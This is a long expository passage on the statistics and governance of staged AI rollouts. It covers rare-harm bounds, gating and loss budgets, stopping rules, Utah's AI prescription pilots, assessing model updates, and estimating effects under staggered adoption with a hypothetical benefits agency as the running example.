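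The rule also treats each claim as a separate chance for harm. If the fault occurs only in offices that keep addresses in an old database, the relevant sample size is 12 offices, not 12,000 claims. Even if the trial records no harm, about a fifth of offices elsewhere could have the fault. A software update can also introduce a fault that the trial version did not have.

Now suppose the true risk is one in a million. The chance of seeing even one event in the trial is 1.2%. To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the agency would need three million AI-assisted claims without an event. Its 12 offices decide 28,800 claims a year, so this would take 104 years.

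Showing that the system had made such an event more common would be even harder, because caseworkers sometimes send letters to the wrong address without AI. If the risk without the system is one in a million and the system doubles it, the agency would need about 24 million claims with the system and 24 million without it to have 80% power to detect the increase. This estimate ignores differences between offices and periods, so the real number would be higher.

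The trial could also miss a risk higher than that. If the risk is one in 10,000, there is a 30% chance that no case occurs in 12,000 claims. After full rollout, the agency would expect about three cases a year.

### Ways to learn about rare harms

The agency can count near-misses, which are mistakes that somebody catches before they do damage. Suppose the system puts a dangerous address into one draft in 10,000 and caseworkers catch 99 out of 100 of these. The harm then reaches a claimant once in a million claims, but a trial of 12,000 drafts has about a 70% chance of producing at least one near-miss. If reviewers examine all 12,000 drafts and find no dangerous address, the upper limit for the rate of such drafts is 1 in 4,000. If caseworkers miss 1% of them, the upper limit for harm is 1 in 400,000.

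This calculation is only as accurate as the 1% figure. The agency could check that figure by planting false addresses in practice drafts that won't be sent, then counting how many the caseworkers catch. But caseworkers may look harder during an exercise, and less carefully after a year of good drafts. The false addresses that are hardest to spot are the most likely to reach a claimant, so a test that used only obvious mistakes would overstate the catch rate. Near-misses are most useful for prompting the agency to fix faults early, which doesn't require a precise rate.

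Intermediate outcomes are events that can lead to a harm and occur more often than it does. The hepatitis B study in The Gambia used chronic infection as an early sign of the vaccine's effect on liver cancer. Similarly, the agency could count wrongful refusals instead of the evictions that sometimes follow them.

The hepatitis study could rely on a well-understood link between infection and cancer, but the agency knows less about how a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction. Suppose one wrongful refusal in 50 used to end in eviction, mostly because a phone call could correct the others. If the AI system repeats the mistake when the claimant reapplies, the proportion could rise to one in 20. Evictions would then more than double even if the number of wrongful refusals stayed the same. An improvement in an intermediate outcome is good evidence about the harm only if the new system doesn't change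 the steps between them. The agency should follow some of the wrongly refused claimants to check whether it does.

Pooling data across sites gives more cases to study. A hundred agencies the size of this one would handle three million claims in just over a year. They would have to use the same version of the system, define a harmful event in the same way and report every case, including those that embarrass them. Suppliers could make reporting a condition of the contract, but it would be better for an independent body to keep the records, because suppliers have a product to sell.

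The pooled limit is an average, so one agency with 1% of the claims could have a risk many times higher than the rest without raising it much. The three million people in the data have also already been exposed to the system, so pooling limits the harm only if somebody reads the reports as they arrive. Staging the launch between agencies would also keep a group waiting for a while, which could help show whether AI caused the events.

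A trial can also compare its results with an external benchmark, a rate from people outside the trial. Drug researchers do this when a harm is rare but also occurs without the drug. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* followed an inhaled painkiller that emergency staff give to injured patients. The researchers planned for 1,250 patients, enough to put the risk of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But they expected about 16 cases even if the drug caused none, so a simple limit would have been of little use. They therefore added a comparison group of similar size from the same period, and a much larger one from another time. The larger group gives more statistical power, but the comparison can be distorted if the background rate changed between the two periods.

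Driverless cars raise the same issues on a larger scale. Slightly more than one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars are no worse. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its record on more common events, such as crashes that cause injuries, with estimates for human drivers. This requires no waiting group, but both sets of figures must cover the same kinds of events under similar conditions. People often don't report minor crashes to the police, while a driverless car records nearly everything, which makes the car look worse than it is. But a benchmark that includes drunk drivers, old vehicles and dangerous roads can make a new taxi in good weather look better than it is. Even a fair comparison of injury crashes doesn't establish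 whether driverless cars are as safe on deaths, since fatal crashes may have different causes.

The agency would face similar difficulties if it compared its number of misdirected letters with a national figure, because other agencies probably count only the cases that lead to a complaint. If this agency checks every letter, the AI system could look worse than caseworkers who misdirect letters just as often. For a fair comparison, the agency would have to count only complaints on both sides, or pay reviewers to check letters from offices that do not use AI.

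Sometimes the agency can remove the risk without measuring it. It could stop the system from handling addresses and instead take them from a protected record that only a caseworker can change. That would add a little time to each claim, but the agency would not need three million claims to justify it.

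## Setting the conditions for moving to the next wave

A gate is a condition, set in advance, that a rollout must meet before the next wave starts. The benefits agency might delay wave 2 until reviewers have decided wave 1's claims a second time and compared the errors with those in the waiting offices. Without gates, an agency starts the next wave on the scheduled date, regardless of what happened to the claimants in wave 1.

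### Fixed dates or flexible ones

A researcher wants the agency to fix every start date before period 1 and keep to the schedule, but a cautious manager wants to speed up if the system does well, slow down if the results are unclear, and stop if the system does harm.

If a manager decides when to start the next wave by looking at the results so far, the average result over many rollouts will make the system look better than it is. Suppose the system has no effect, but wave 1 gets good results in period 2 by chance. The manager starts all the other offices at once, which leaves no offices to compare against, so later figures can't show that the result was luck. If wave 1 gets bad results by chance instead, the manager holds the rollout, the comparison continues, and the next period's figures correct the mistake.

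Managers distort the comparison more if they also choose which office goes next, because a lottery no longer sets the order. A workable compromise is to keep the lottery's order and let results change only the dates, under a rule the agency writes down beforehand. Statisticians can then simulate thousands of rollouts under that rule to see how much it distorts the comparison.

The rule must also specify whether the next wave goes ahead unless there is evidence of harm, or waits until there is evidence of safety. This choice makes a large difference when there is little data. After period 2, for example, a test for harm at the usual 5% significance level would fail to detect a one-percentage-point increase in the error rate about two-thirds of the time.

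A gate is only useful if the results arrive in time. Appeals take months, so the agency has to rely on reviewers who decide the claims again within weeks. Early results may also reflect staff inexperience. A researcher told Prost and colleagues that in a French study of falls among older people, clinics had three months to set things up before the team counted their staff as trained. The agency could likewise exclude the first few weeks when it estimates the system's lasting effect. It should still count errors from those weeks as harm, since they hurt claimants just as much.

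### How software companies widen a release

Software companies have partly automated these decisions. Zhao, Liu and Deb (2019), in *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework*, describe a method from the ride-hailing company Uber that works like this:

1. Engineers turn on a new feature for a small share of users, perhaps 1%, and pick a control group of the same size at random.
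2. Software compares the two groups continuously on measures such as app crashes and completed orders. If the feature seems to do harm, the developers get an alert and they or the system can turn it off.
3. If there is no alert, an algorithm calculates how many users can have the feature in the next stage, up to half of them.
4. Once there are enough data to detect the smallest harm the developers care about, everyone gets the feature.

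The two groups stay the same size to prevent the mistake that hid the harm in the twelve-office grid, where the AI results came mostly from later dates than the results without AI.

Step 3 is necessary because a lack of alerts may only mean that too few users have the feature. Zhao and colleagues compare three ways of doing it. A time-based schedule fixes the percentages in advance, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% on successive days. A power-based schedule chooses the number of users needed to detect a given harm. A risk-based schedule expands as fast as it can while keeping the likely damage within a limit:

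Pr(N × δ ≤ −C | data) ≤ R

Here N is the total number of users who will have had the feature by the end of the next stage, and δ is its effect on, say, the share of users who place an order. C is the largest loss the developers will tolerate, and R is the probability they accept of exceeding it. If the evidence so far puts δ at about m, with standard deviation s, the largest permissible N is

N = −C ÷ (m + s × Φ⁻¹(R))

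Φ⁻¹(R) is the point on the standard normal curve with probability R below it, which is −1.28 when R is 10%. The bracket is therefore a pessimistic estimate of the effect. As data accumulate, s shrinks, the pessimistic estimate moves closer to m, and a harmless feature can reach more users. If the pessimistic estimate shows no loss, the formula sets no limit. Before the first stage there are no data, so Zhao and colleagues start from a deliberately pessimistic guess.

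They tested the schedules on data from a real feature that had done no harm, and added an artificial negative effect of about 5% to see how each schedule performed when a feature was harmful. They set R at 10%.

| Schedule | Hours to detect a harmful feature | Hours to release a harmless one fully | Harmful releases that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based, slow | 58 | 67 | 12% |
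| Time-based, fast | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Power-based | 54 | 60 | 14% |
| Risk-based | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The risk-based schedule was the quickest in both cases. But the slow time-based schedule exceeded the loss limit no more often, and with 200 repetitions of each test, the difference between 12% and 14% is not meaningful. Zhao and colleagues advise companies to start with a time-based schedule, which is easy to set up and safe enough for most purposes.

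### A loss budget for the twelve offices

The agency can apply the risk-based idea to its own rollout. Suppose it will tolerate at most 20 extra serious errors per period, and wants to be 95% confident of staying within that. In period 2, the three offices with the system and the nine waiting offices all make serious errors in 4% of decisions. The best estimate of the harm is zero, but the true figure could be higher. The standard error of the difference is

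√[0.04 × 0.96 × (1/1,200 + 1/3,600)] = 0.65 percentage points

The one-sided 95% upper bound is 1.645 times this, or 1.07 points. In an office with 400 claims, that is up to 4.3 extra errors. Since 20 ÷ 4.3 = 4.65, the agency can have the system in four offices in period 3. If the error rates stay equal and the agency adds up the data as it goes, the later steps are:

| Data up to the end of | Claims with AI | Claims without AI | Upper bound (percentage points) | Extra errors per office | Offices allowed next | Offices planned |
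|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 1,200 | 3,600 | 1.07 | 4.3 | 4 | 6 |
| Period 3 | 2,800 | 6,800 | 0.72 | 2.9 | 6 | 9 |
| Period 4 | 5,200 | 9,200 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 8 | 12 |

(The claims without AI leave out the baseline period.)

On the same assumptions, the agency reaches 10 offices in period 6 and all 12 in period 7, four months late. The delay adds 11 office-periods of waiting to the original 18. If the system would have lowered the error rate by one percentage point, the delay results in 44 more wrong decisions for claimants, on top of the 72 already caused by staging. The delay also gives claimants some protection against a bad system. Under the original plan, a system that raised the error rate by one point would cause 24 extra errors in period 3 and 48 in period 5.

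The calculation is sensitive to chance. If the wave 1 offices had made 36 errors in period 2 instead of 48, the upper bound would have fallen just below zero, and the agency could have installed the system everywhere at once. A system with no effect would produce a result at least that good about one time in 16. If the offices had made 60 errors, the limit would have been two offices, and one of the three would have had to stop using the system. The agency should therefore also cap the size of each step.

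More seriously, the arithmetic ignores differences between offices. If the standard deviation between them is one percentage point, as in the power calculation, the upper bound after period 2 rises from 1.07 to 1.5 points. The agency can then have only three offices in period 3, so it cannot expand. Comparing each office's change since the baseline removes lasting differences but adds the random variation from period 1, and the limit is still three. With three baseline periods instead of one, it is just four. The table also pools different periods, which is safe only if there is no background trend.

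The limit of 20 extra errors is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. The 12 offices make 192 serious errors in an ordinary period, so the agency is accepting a rise of about a tenth. The limit applies to the total, so most of the extra errors could affect one small group of claimants.

### One budget for the whole rollout

Both the agency's calculation and Uber's use the same tolerance at every stage, so the chance of breaking the limit at some point can be higher than the stated figure. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, cap the probability for the whole release. The developers choose a total loss budget and a probability δ of overspending it (a different δ from Uber's). They then give each stage t a share of the risk, Δₜ, so that over T stages

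(1 − Δ₁)(1 − Δ₂) … (1 − Δ_T) ≥ 1 − δ

If the risk of exhausting the budget at each stage is no more than that stage's share of the total risk, the chances of getting through each stage multiply to at least 1 − δ. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates how much of the budget has been used and finds the largest group of users for which the risk of exhausting the rest is within that stage's share. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the feature. The amount used can only be estimated, because nobody can observe what the same users would have done without the feature.

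With a 5% risk spread equally over four stages, each stage gets about 1.3%. If the agency used that figure after period 2, it would multiply the standard error by 2.23 instead of 1.645, and could keep the system in three offices but not add a fourth.

Developers can also hold back part of the budget, which is useful when they expect to fix the feature during the release. In simulations of a feature that began badly and improved, releases that had saved some budget expanded faster later. Releases with too small a budget could stall before they reached half of the users. Li and colleagues also looked at a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, where data scientists had set the pace without an explicit budget. That pace roughly matched the schedule the algorithm produced with a rationed budget, although the researchers had to simulate individual users' data for privacy reasons.

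In 5,000 simulated releases of several kinds, the algorithm exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, within the 5% tolerance. It failed when the feature's effect got worse at every stage, because earlier results made the next stage look safer than it was. An agency that starts with its most careful offices could run into this problem, because each wave would catch fewer bad drafts than the last. Choosing the order of offices at random makes this less likely.

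### Looking at the results more than once

Each extra test of the data raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the system has no effect, and the agency tests for one after each of periods 2 to 5 at the usual 5% level. If each test adds the same amount of information, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 13%. Uber's software can check every hour, or 168 times a week.

Zhao and colleagues deal with this by using a wider confidence interval that stays valid however often somebody looks:

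difference ± √{[V(V + h) ÷ h] × [2 ln(1/α) + ln((V + h) ÷ V)]}

V is the variance of the measured difference, α is the acceptable rate of false alarms, and h reflects the effect size the developers expect. After period 2, the agency's V is 0.43. With h = 1 and α = 5%, the interval extends about 2.1 points either side of the estimate, compared with 1.3 for a single look. On Uber's data, the method still gave too many false alarms until Zhao and colleagues accounted for repeated use of the app by the same person. Claims from the same office raise a similar problem.

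An agency that looks at the data only four times can use simpler rules from clinical trials. Pocock's rule requires a significance level of about 1.8% at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts strict and relaxes, with levels of about 0.005%, 0.4%, 1.9% and 4.3%. Both keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

These rules treat benefit and harm alike, but the agency doesn't have to. It could pause the rollout on weak evidence of harm and withdraw the system only on stronger evidence. The table shows how often a system that adds one percentage point would fail a gate at each look, calculated from the planned schedule with the Hussey and Hughes formula.

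| Results up to the end of | Standard error | Fails a one-sided 5% test | Fails a one-sided 20% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 0.80 | 34% | 66% |
| Period 3 | 0.55 | 57% | 84% |
| Period 4 | 0.46 | 70% | 91% |

The looser test catches far more harm, nearly twice as much early on. A system with no effect would fail it one time in five at each look, but holding back such a system doesn't hurt claimants. A system that removes one percentage point would fail it after period 2 only about 2% of the time. Holding the rollout on weak evidence of harm therefore seems worthwhile for claimants, though managers may disagree if it leaves their trainers idle.

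Some events should stop the rollout without any test. If the system puts a claimant's new address in a letter to a violent former partner, the cause is plain, and the agency should act without waiting for a second case.

### Stopping for harm and stopping for benefit

If the agency stops the rollout because of harm, the waiting group avoids the system and the claimants in the early offices are worse off. Uber can turn off a bad feature and restore the old version, but a wrongful refusal stays in force after the software is turned off. An agency that withdraws the system should therefore review the decisions it made with it, starting with the refusals.

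If the agency stops the comparison for clear benefit, every remaining office starts as soon as its staff can be trained. This shortens the wait, but it ends the comparison before the agency has learned much about minorities or about effects that take longer to appear. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the benefit. After period 2, a simple comparison is significant at the 5% level only if the observed difference is at least 1.28 points. If the true reduction is half a point, an agency that stops on that result will report a benefit more than two and a half times the true one.

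That is a reason to use a strict early standard for benefit, such as the O'Brien–Fleming rule, but the strictness harms the people still waiting. If wave 4 waits one more period, its offices make 12 errors that a system with a one-point benefit would have prevented. Once equipoise ends, the agency should stop making people wait, even if the trial was due to run longer.

In clinical trials, an independent monitoring board often recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Its members see the interim results for each group, which the people running the trial usually do not. Prost and colleagues think a stepped-wedge trial would presumably need stopping rules like those of a parallel trial.

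The agency particularly needs such a board because its managers may have promised the minister a launch date, the supplier wants a success to show other customers, and even the researchers have a reason to let the trial run to the end. A suitable board might include a statistician, a welfare adviser, an experienced caseworker from another agency and somebody who has claimed benefits. It should have the power to delay the next wave on its own authority, and the managers should have to publish their reasons if they overrule it. The board can see the figures as they arrive, while everyone else waits for the results the agency publishes at each gate.

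### Utah's gates for AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah allowed a company called Nolla Health to test an AI system that issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. The company describes it as the first pilot of its kind that an American state regulator has authorised. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports three stages:

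| | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| Stage 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| Stage 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not fixed |

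The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and to get written approval from the state before moving to the next stage. The agreement runs for 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service.

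The pilot has several strengths. The people who want to expand it cannot do so alone, and two doctors can stop a bad prescription before it reaches an early patient. The agreement target is also fairly demanding. If physicians would agree with only 90% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, the system would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100.

The target of no serious adverse events provides much weaker evidence. By the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3% after 100 patients without an event, and 0.6% after 500. The company calls acne treatment low-risk, so a system could prescribe rather badly and still meet the target.

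The pilot also has no control group, so it can show whether doctors accept the prescriptions but not whether patients do better than they would have otherwise. Doctors' agreement is an imperfect measure of patients' health, because a doctor who sees the system's proposal first may approve something they would not have chosen themselves. If some patients get a rash, the pilot cannot show whether fewer would have had one under a dermatologist's care.

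The company could easily have added a comparison. It could have randomly assigned willing patients to start treatment either immediately or eight weeks later, and scanned everyone's face at both points. Doctors who did not know which patients had been treated could then have judged the scans. Patients in the waiting half could still have seen a doctor in the meantime. Eight weeks is a modest wait for most people with acne, but not for those with severe cases, who should not be in the trial.

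Utah's earlier pilot, in which a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, usefully sets a separate condition for each class of drug. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must check the first 250 renewals in a class before the system can renew drugs of that class on its own. A good record with common drugs therefore does not allow the system to renew rare ones unchecked. The benefits agency could do the same with types of claim, and keep full checks on disability claims long after it has relaxed them for simpler ones.

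### When the rules or the system change midway

The next wave often gets something different from the last, but gates are designed as if both will get the same thing. In the Zambian antenatal clinics that Prost and colleagues studied, official guidance on which patients should get HIV drugs changed during the rollout, and the researchers kept the old threshold for their evaluation. Another team had to return the funding for a stepped-wedge trial because the health board had started a competing programme.

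A new policy in the middle of a parallel trial should affect both groups similarly. In a stepped wedge, its effect on the result depends on how many clusters have already switched. If Parliament changes the benefit rules in period 4 of the agency's plan, the nine offices that have switched will be using a system that may still apply the old rules, while the other three will have caseworkers who have read the new ones. The trial would then measure how well the system handles a change in the law, which is useful to know but isn't what the agency set out to learn.

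Trial teams also change the programme themselves, and Prost and colleagues accept that the changes to the publicity in Burkina Faso may have affected the results. They favour writing the programme down at the start, allowing teams to refine it but not redesign it, and recording any changes. Some adaptation may be necessary, because staff who cannot adapt a programme to their own clinic may drop it when the trial ends.

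Refinement is harder to tell from redesign with AI. A supplier may describe an update as minor even though it changes thousands of drafts. Before accepting an update, the agency should run the old and new versions on the same recent claims and count how often the drafts differ. In Utah, any change to the methods and safety protocol in Nolla's proposal needs written approval signed by all parties.

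The agency should also start collecting evidence afresh after a large update. Under the loss budget, six offices have the system in period 4. If the supplier replaces the model at the start of that period, the agency has only 2,400 claims from which to judge the new version. If error rates are again equal, the upper bound is 0.93 points, or 3.7 extra errors per office, so the agency can use the system in five offices in period 5 instead of eight. An agency that keeps accepting large updates may never extend the system to all 12 offices.

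It can avoid some of this by asking the supplier to freeze the system between gates, except for urgent repairs. It can also stage the update by giving the new version to half of the offices that already use the system while the others keep the old one. This compares the two versions directly without denying anyone AI for the test.

### Judging an update from an earlier trial

Repeating a trial for every update would be slow and expensive. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, work out what an earlier randomised trial can show about a model that was not in it. They give a range for the new model's results by sorting the cases into three kinds:

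- If a model in the trial gave the same output for such a case and was just as accurate overall, the trial shows what to expect.
- If the matching model was less accurate than the new one, its results are the worst to expect. If it was more accurate, they are the best.
- If no model in the trial gave that output for such a case, anything could happen, so the range runs from the worst possible outcome to the best.

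Overall accuracy matters because people respond to it. A doctor who has heard many false alarms may ignore a correct one.

Suppose that in the agency's trial, 3% of decisions made with the system contained serious errors, compared with 4% in the waiting offices. The supplier now offers an update that is equally accurate overall. It gives the same drafts as before on nine claims out of ten and leaves the tenth to the caseworker. The waiting offices have already shown how caseworkers decide claims without a draft. If the 3% and 4% hold for the claims concerned, the expected error rate is

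0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 4% = 3.1%

The agency could probably accept that update without a new trial. But if the update drafts the opposite decision on that tenth of claims, their error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, because nobody has seen what caseworkers do with such drafts. The overall rate could then be anything from 2.7% to 12.7%. The agency could guarantee an overall rate below 4% only if the update changed no more than about 1% of the drafts. The method works well for updates that make a system more cautious, but badly for updates that make it do something new.

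It also assumes that, for the same output, a more accurate model never leads to worse outcomes, and that there is a neutral output, such as raising no alarm or leaving the case to a person, after which people act as they would without AI. The outcome must have a known minimum and maximum, and the model must affect people only through its outputs and its overall accuracy.

The assumption about accuracy may well fail at the agency. As the system improves, caseworkers may read its drafts less carefully, so the remaining bad drafts would be more likely to become bad decisions. The neutral output is also doubtful, because caseworkers who have relied on drafts for a year may have become worse at deciding claims alone.

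A trial that includes two models of different accuracy can test both assumptions. Researchers compare outcomes in cases where the two models gave the same output. If outcomes were worse with the more accurate model, the assumption about accuracy is false. If outcomes differed when both models gave the neutral output, the assumption about neutrality is false. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend testing several models in a trial from the start, which also means the trial can help judge a wider range of later updates. Passing these tests does not prove that the assumptions hold for the next model.

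They also warn against accepting an update just because it is more accurate. In their simulation, a system alerts doctors to patients who are about to fall ill. Alerts do little for the patients at highest risk, presumably because doctors are already watching them. A model that concentrates on these patients is right 62.5% of the time, and 48% of patients survive. A model that alerts doctors to everyone else is right only 47.5% of the time, but 71% survive.

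The method fits alarms and diagnoses better than written drafts. Two versions of the agency's system may both recommend refusal but give different reasons, and a caseworker may accept one and question the other. If the agency treats the two drafts as the same output because their recommendations match, it assumes that the wording doesn't affect what the caseworker does.

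## Estimating the effect from staggered start dates

In a staged rollout, decisions made with AI tend to come from later periods, so comparing all decisions made with AI to all those made without it mixes the system's effect with any background trend. In the benefits agency's grid, the office-periods with AI fall two periods later on average than those without it. If the rate of serious errors is rising by a quarter of a percentage point per period for other reasons, a system with no effect will appear to raise it by half a point.

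The usual remedy is a regression with a separate term for each office and each period, such as the Hussey and Hughes model behind the agency's power calculation. This regression isolates the system's effect only if that effect stays the same however long an office has used the system. If the effect grows or fades over time, the estimate can be badly wrong, even when the agency has chosen the order of offices at random.

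### Two offices and three periods

Suppose offices A and B each make 16 serious errors per period without AI, with no background trend. A starts using the system in period 2 and B in period 3. The system adds 1 error in an office's first period of use and 3 in its second.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 16 | **17** | **19** |
| Office B | 16 | 16 | **17** |

(Bold figures are periods with AI.)

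The system never does anything but harm, yet the regression puts its effect at exactly zero. With two offices and three periods, the estimate is the average of two comparisons:

- From period 1 to period 2, A's errors rise by 1 and B's do not change, which gives +1.
- From period 2 to period 3, B's errors rise by 1 and A's rise by 2, which gives −1.

The first comparison is sound because B is still waiting. The second uses A as the comparison for B, although A already has the system. That would be fine if AI always added the same number of errors, because A's errors would then change between periods 2 and 3 only for background reasons. Here AI makes them rise, and the regression subtracts that rise from B's. The fitted model instead attributes the harm to a background rise of 2 errors in both offices and to A being a worse office than B by one error.

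If the system adds 4 errors in the second period of use, the second comparison gives −2 and the estimate is −0.5, so a harmful system seems to prevent errors. This version comes from de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2018), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, who write the estimate as a weighted sum of the true effects:

estimate = 1 × (A in period 2) + ½ × (B in period 3) − ½ × (A in period 3)

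Because of the minus sign, every extra error that AI causes in A in period 3 lowers the estimated harm by half an error. When an effect fades, the estimate is too high instead. If staff make 3 extra errors while learning the system and 1 extra error afterwards, the estimate is 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4, which is more than the system adds in any period.

### Harms that build up

If caseworkers who rely on drafts gradually lose skill, the harm will grow the longer an office uses the system. The standard regression is poorly suited to detecting such harm.

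*Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials* (Kenny, Voldal and colleagues, 2021) derives the weights for a regular stepped-wedge trial of any size. The weights depend on the number of waves and on how much of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between offices. The table shows the weights for the agency's four waves, using the figures from its power calculation. The last row describes a harm that builds up.

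| Period of use | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the standard estimate | 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Rise in the error rate (percentage points) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Under the staged plan, this system causes 60 extra serious errors in the 12,000 claims decided with it, which raises the serious error rate by 0.5 percentage points. The standard regression would, on average, show a fall of 0.13 points. Checking more claims per office moves this estimate further from the truth, because as chance variation shrinks, the weights approach 1.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, and the estimated fall grows to 0.25 points.

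The problem also arises in real studies. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille found that 20% of the empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2012 used this kind of regression. *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021) reports that in a study of countries that abolished primary school fees at different dates, about 26% of the country-years without fees had negative weights. Negative weights don't bias the estimate if the effect is constant, so they are a reason to check the result but don't prove it wrong.

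### Estimating an effect for each period of use

Kenny and colleagues recommend models that estimate a separate effect for each exposure time. The agency would then have four estimates, one for each period of use, and could report all four, their average, or the last one as the best guide to the long run. If the harm were as shown in the table, these estimates would on average equal the true figures.

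The extra flexibility makes the estimates less precise. By the same method as the power calculation, the standard error of the average effect is 0.64 percentage points, compared with 0.44 for the single effect in the standard model. The smallest change the agency can expect to detect rises from 1.2 to 1.8 points. The precision of the estimates for individual periods of use varies widely, with a standard error of 0.47 for the first period and 1.07 for the fourth. The fourth period matters most for loss of skill, and the agency could expect to detect an effect in that period only if it reached about 3 points.

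Kenny and colleagues also describe models that assume the effect follows a smooth curve, which preserves some precision if the assumption is right. An agency that expects skill to decline slowly could justify a smooth curve, but it would be a poor choice if the supplier replaced the model halfway through. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* that when every cluster gets a second intervention on top of the first, researchers cannot separate all the effects of the two by exposure time without further assumptions.

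### Using only offices that are still waiting

Economists have approached the same problem by removing the bad comparisons. Their basic tool, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels, as in the first example of the twelve offices. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, extend it to staggered starts. They estimate a separate effect for each starting group in each period:

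effect = (change in the group since the period before it started) − (change in the comparison group over the same time)

Researchers compare places that have the intervention with places that never get it or, if everyone gets it eventually, with places that do not have it yet. They then average the separate effects, using openly chosen weights based, for instance, on exposure time.

For offices A and B, this method gives an effect of 1 for the first period of use and no estimate for the second, because no office is still waiting in period 3. The larger harm goes unmeasured, but the method does not give a false estimate of zero. In the agency's plan, it can estimate wave 1's effect in periods 2, 3 and 4, wave 2's in periods 3 and 4, and wave 3's in period 4. The estimate for wave 1's third period of use relies on a comparison with the three offices of wave 4 and has a standard error of about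 1.1 points. No such comparison exists for the fourth period of use. The exposure-time model estimates that effect by assuming that the first-period effect measured in earlier waves also holds in wave 4, and by making the same kind of assumption about later periods of use in waves 3 and 2.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method avoids the bad comparisons by looking at groups only at the moment they switch and comparing them with groups whose situation does not change at that moment. In a staged rollout this captures the first period of use, so it would miss a slow loss of skill. A third method, usually called imputation, estimates the office and period effects from the data on waiting offices alone, uses them to predict what each office with AI would have done without it, and subtracts the prediction from the actual result. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) notes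 that the period effect cannot be estimated from such data once every unit has the intervention, so this method too stops working when no office is waiting.

A study of AI coding tools shows how much the choice can matter. He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed 806 open-source software projects that started using Cursor, an AI coding assistant, at different times, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with similar projects that had not adopted it and analyzed the data in three ways.

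| Estimated change after adoption | Standard regression | Imputation | Callaway and Sant'Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +17.8% | +2.6% | −0.7% |
| Lines of code added | +82.7% | +28.6% | +53.6% |
| Complexity of the code | +26.0% | +41.6% | −3.8% |

Commits rose by 55% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, according to the imputation method, and then the gain disappeared. Both newer methods show little lasting change in commits. The standard regression exaggerates a benefit that fades, as it did with the learning errors in the two-office example. Complexity stayed high, and the standard regression's estimate for it is lower than the imputation estimate.

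The methods give different results for complexity, which matters more because the paper's main warning is about code quality. The Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it neither confirms the increase nor rules out a moderate one. He and colleagues point out that many of their monthly groups had fewer than 100 projects, and that the methods adjust differently for things that change over time, such as the number of contributors. They prefer the imputation result but advise caution about it. The brief gain in speed seems well supported, while the lasting rise in complexity seems likely but unsettled.

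The standard regression can come close to the true effect. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) simulated 5,000 software teams both with and without AI tools, so the true effect is known: AI raised the release failure rate by 4.14 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison gave 4.53, because failures were rising anyway, the standard regression gave 3.82, and the Callaway and Sant'Anna method gave 4.33. The standard regression's error was modest, probably because about 30% of the teams never adopted AI and so provided a sound comparison throughout, whereas a stepped-wedge trial has no such group.

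### Which clock the effect follows

Even an analysis without negative weights may reveal little about the effects of long use. *Surrogate-Assisted Estimation of Exposure-Time Effects* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when researchers compare places with and without the intervention in each period, then average the results over the periods. In a trial with seven periods and equal waves, the first five periods of use get weights of 0.46, 0.26, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04, so nearly three-quarters of the weight falls on the first two.

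Early periods of use get more weight because every wave contributes one, but only the first waves reach a late period while others are still waiting. With the agency's four waves, the weights on the first three periods of use are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. For the harm that builds up, this comparison would show a rise of 0.25 points, half the average over those three periods. Two agencies with the same system and different schedules could therefore correctly publish different effects.

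Slow outcomes make the shortage worse. Li and colleagues simulated a version of the Washington State trial of medicine for patients' sexual partners in which the outcome took 12 months to appear. When the study ended, 85% of the records in the last wave had no outcome yet. They fill in the missing outcomes using a quicker measure available for everybody, which works only if its link with the later outcome is known and stable. They also found that putting a larger share of the clusters in the last wave could roughly halve the variance of the estimated effect at the longest exposure, because those clusters are the only ones left for comparison. For the agency, that would mean making more offices wait the longest.

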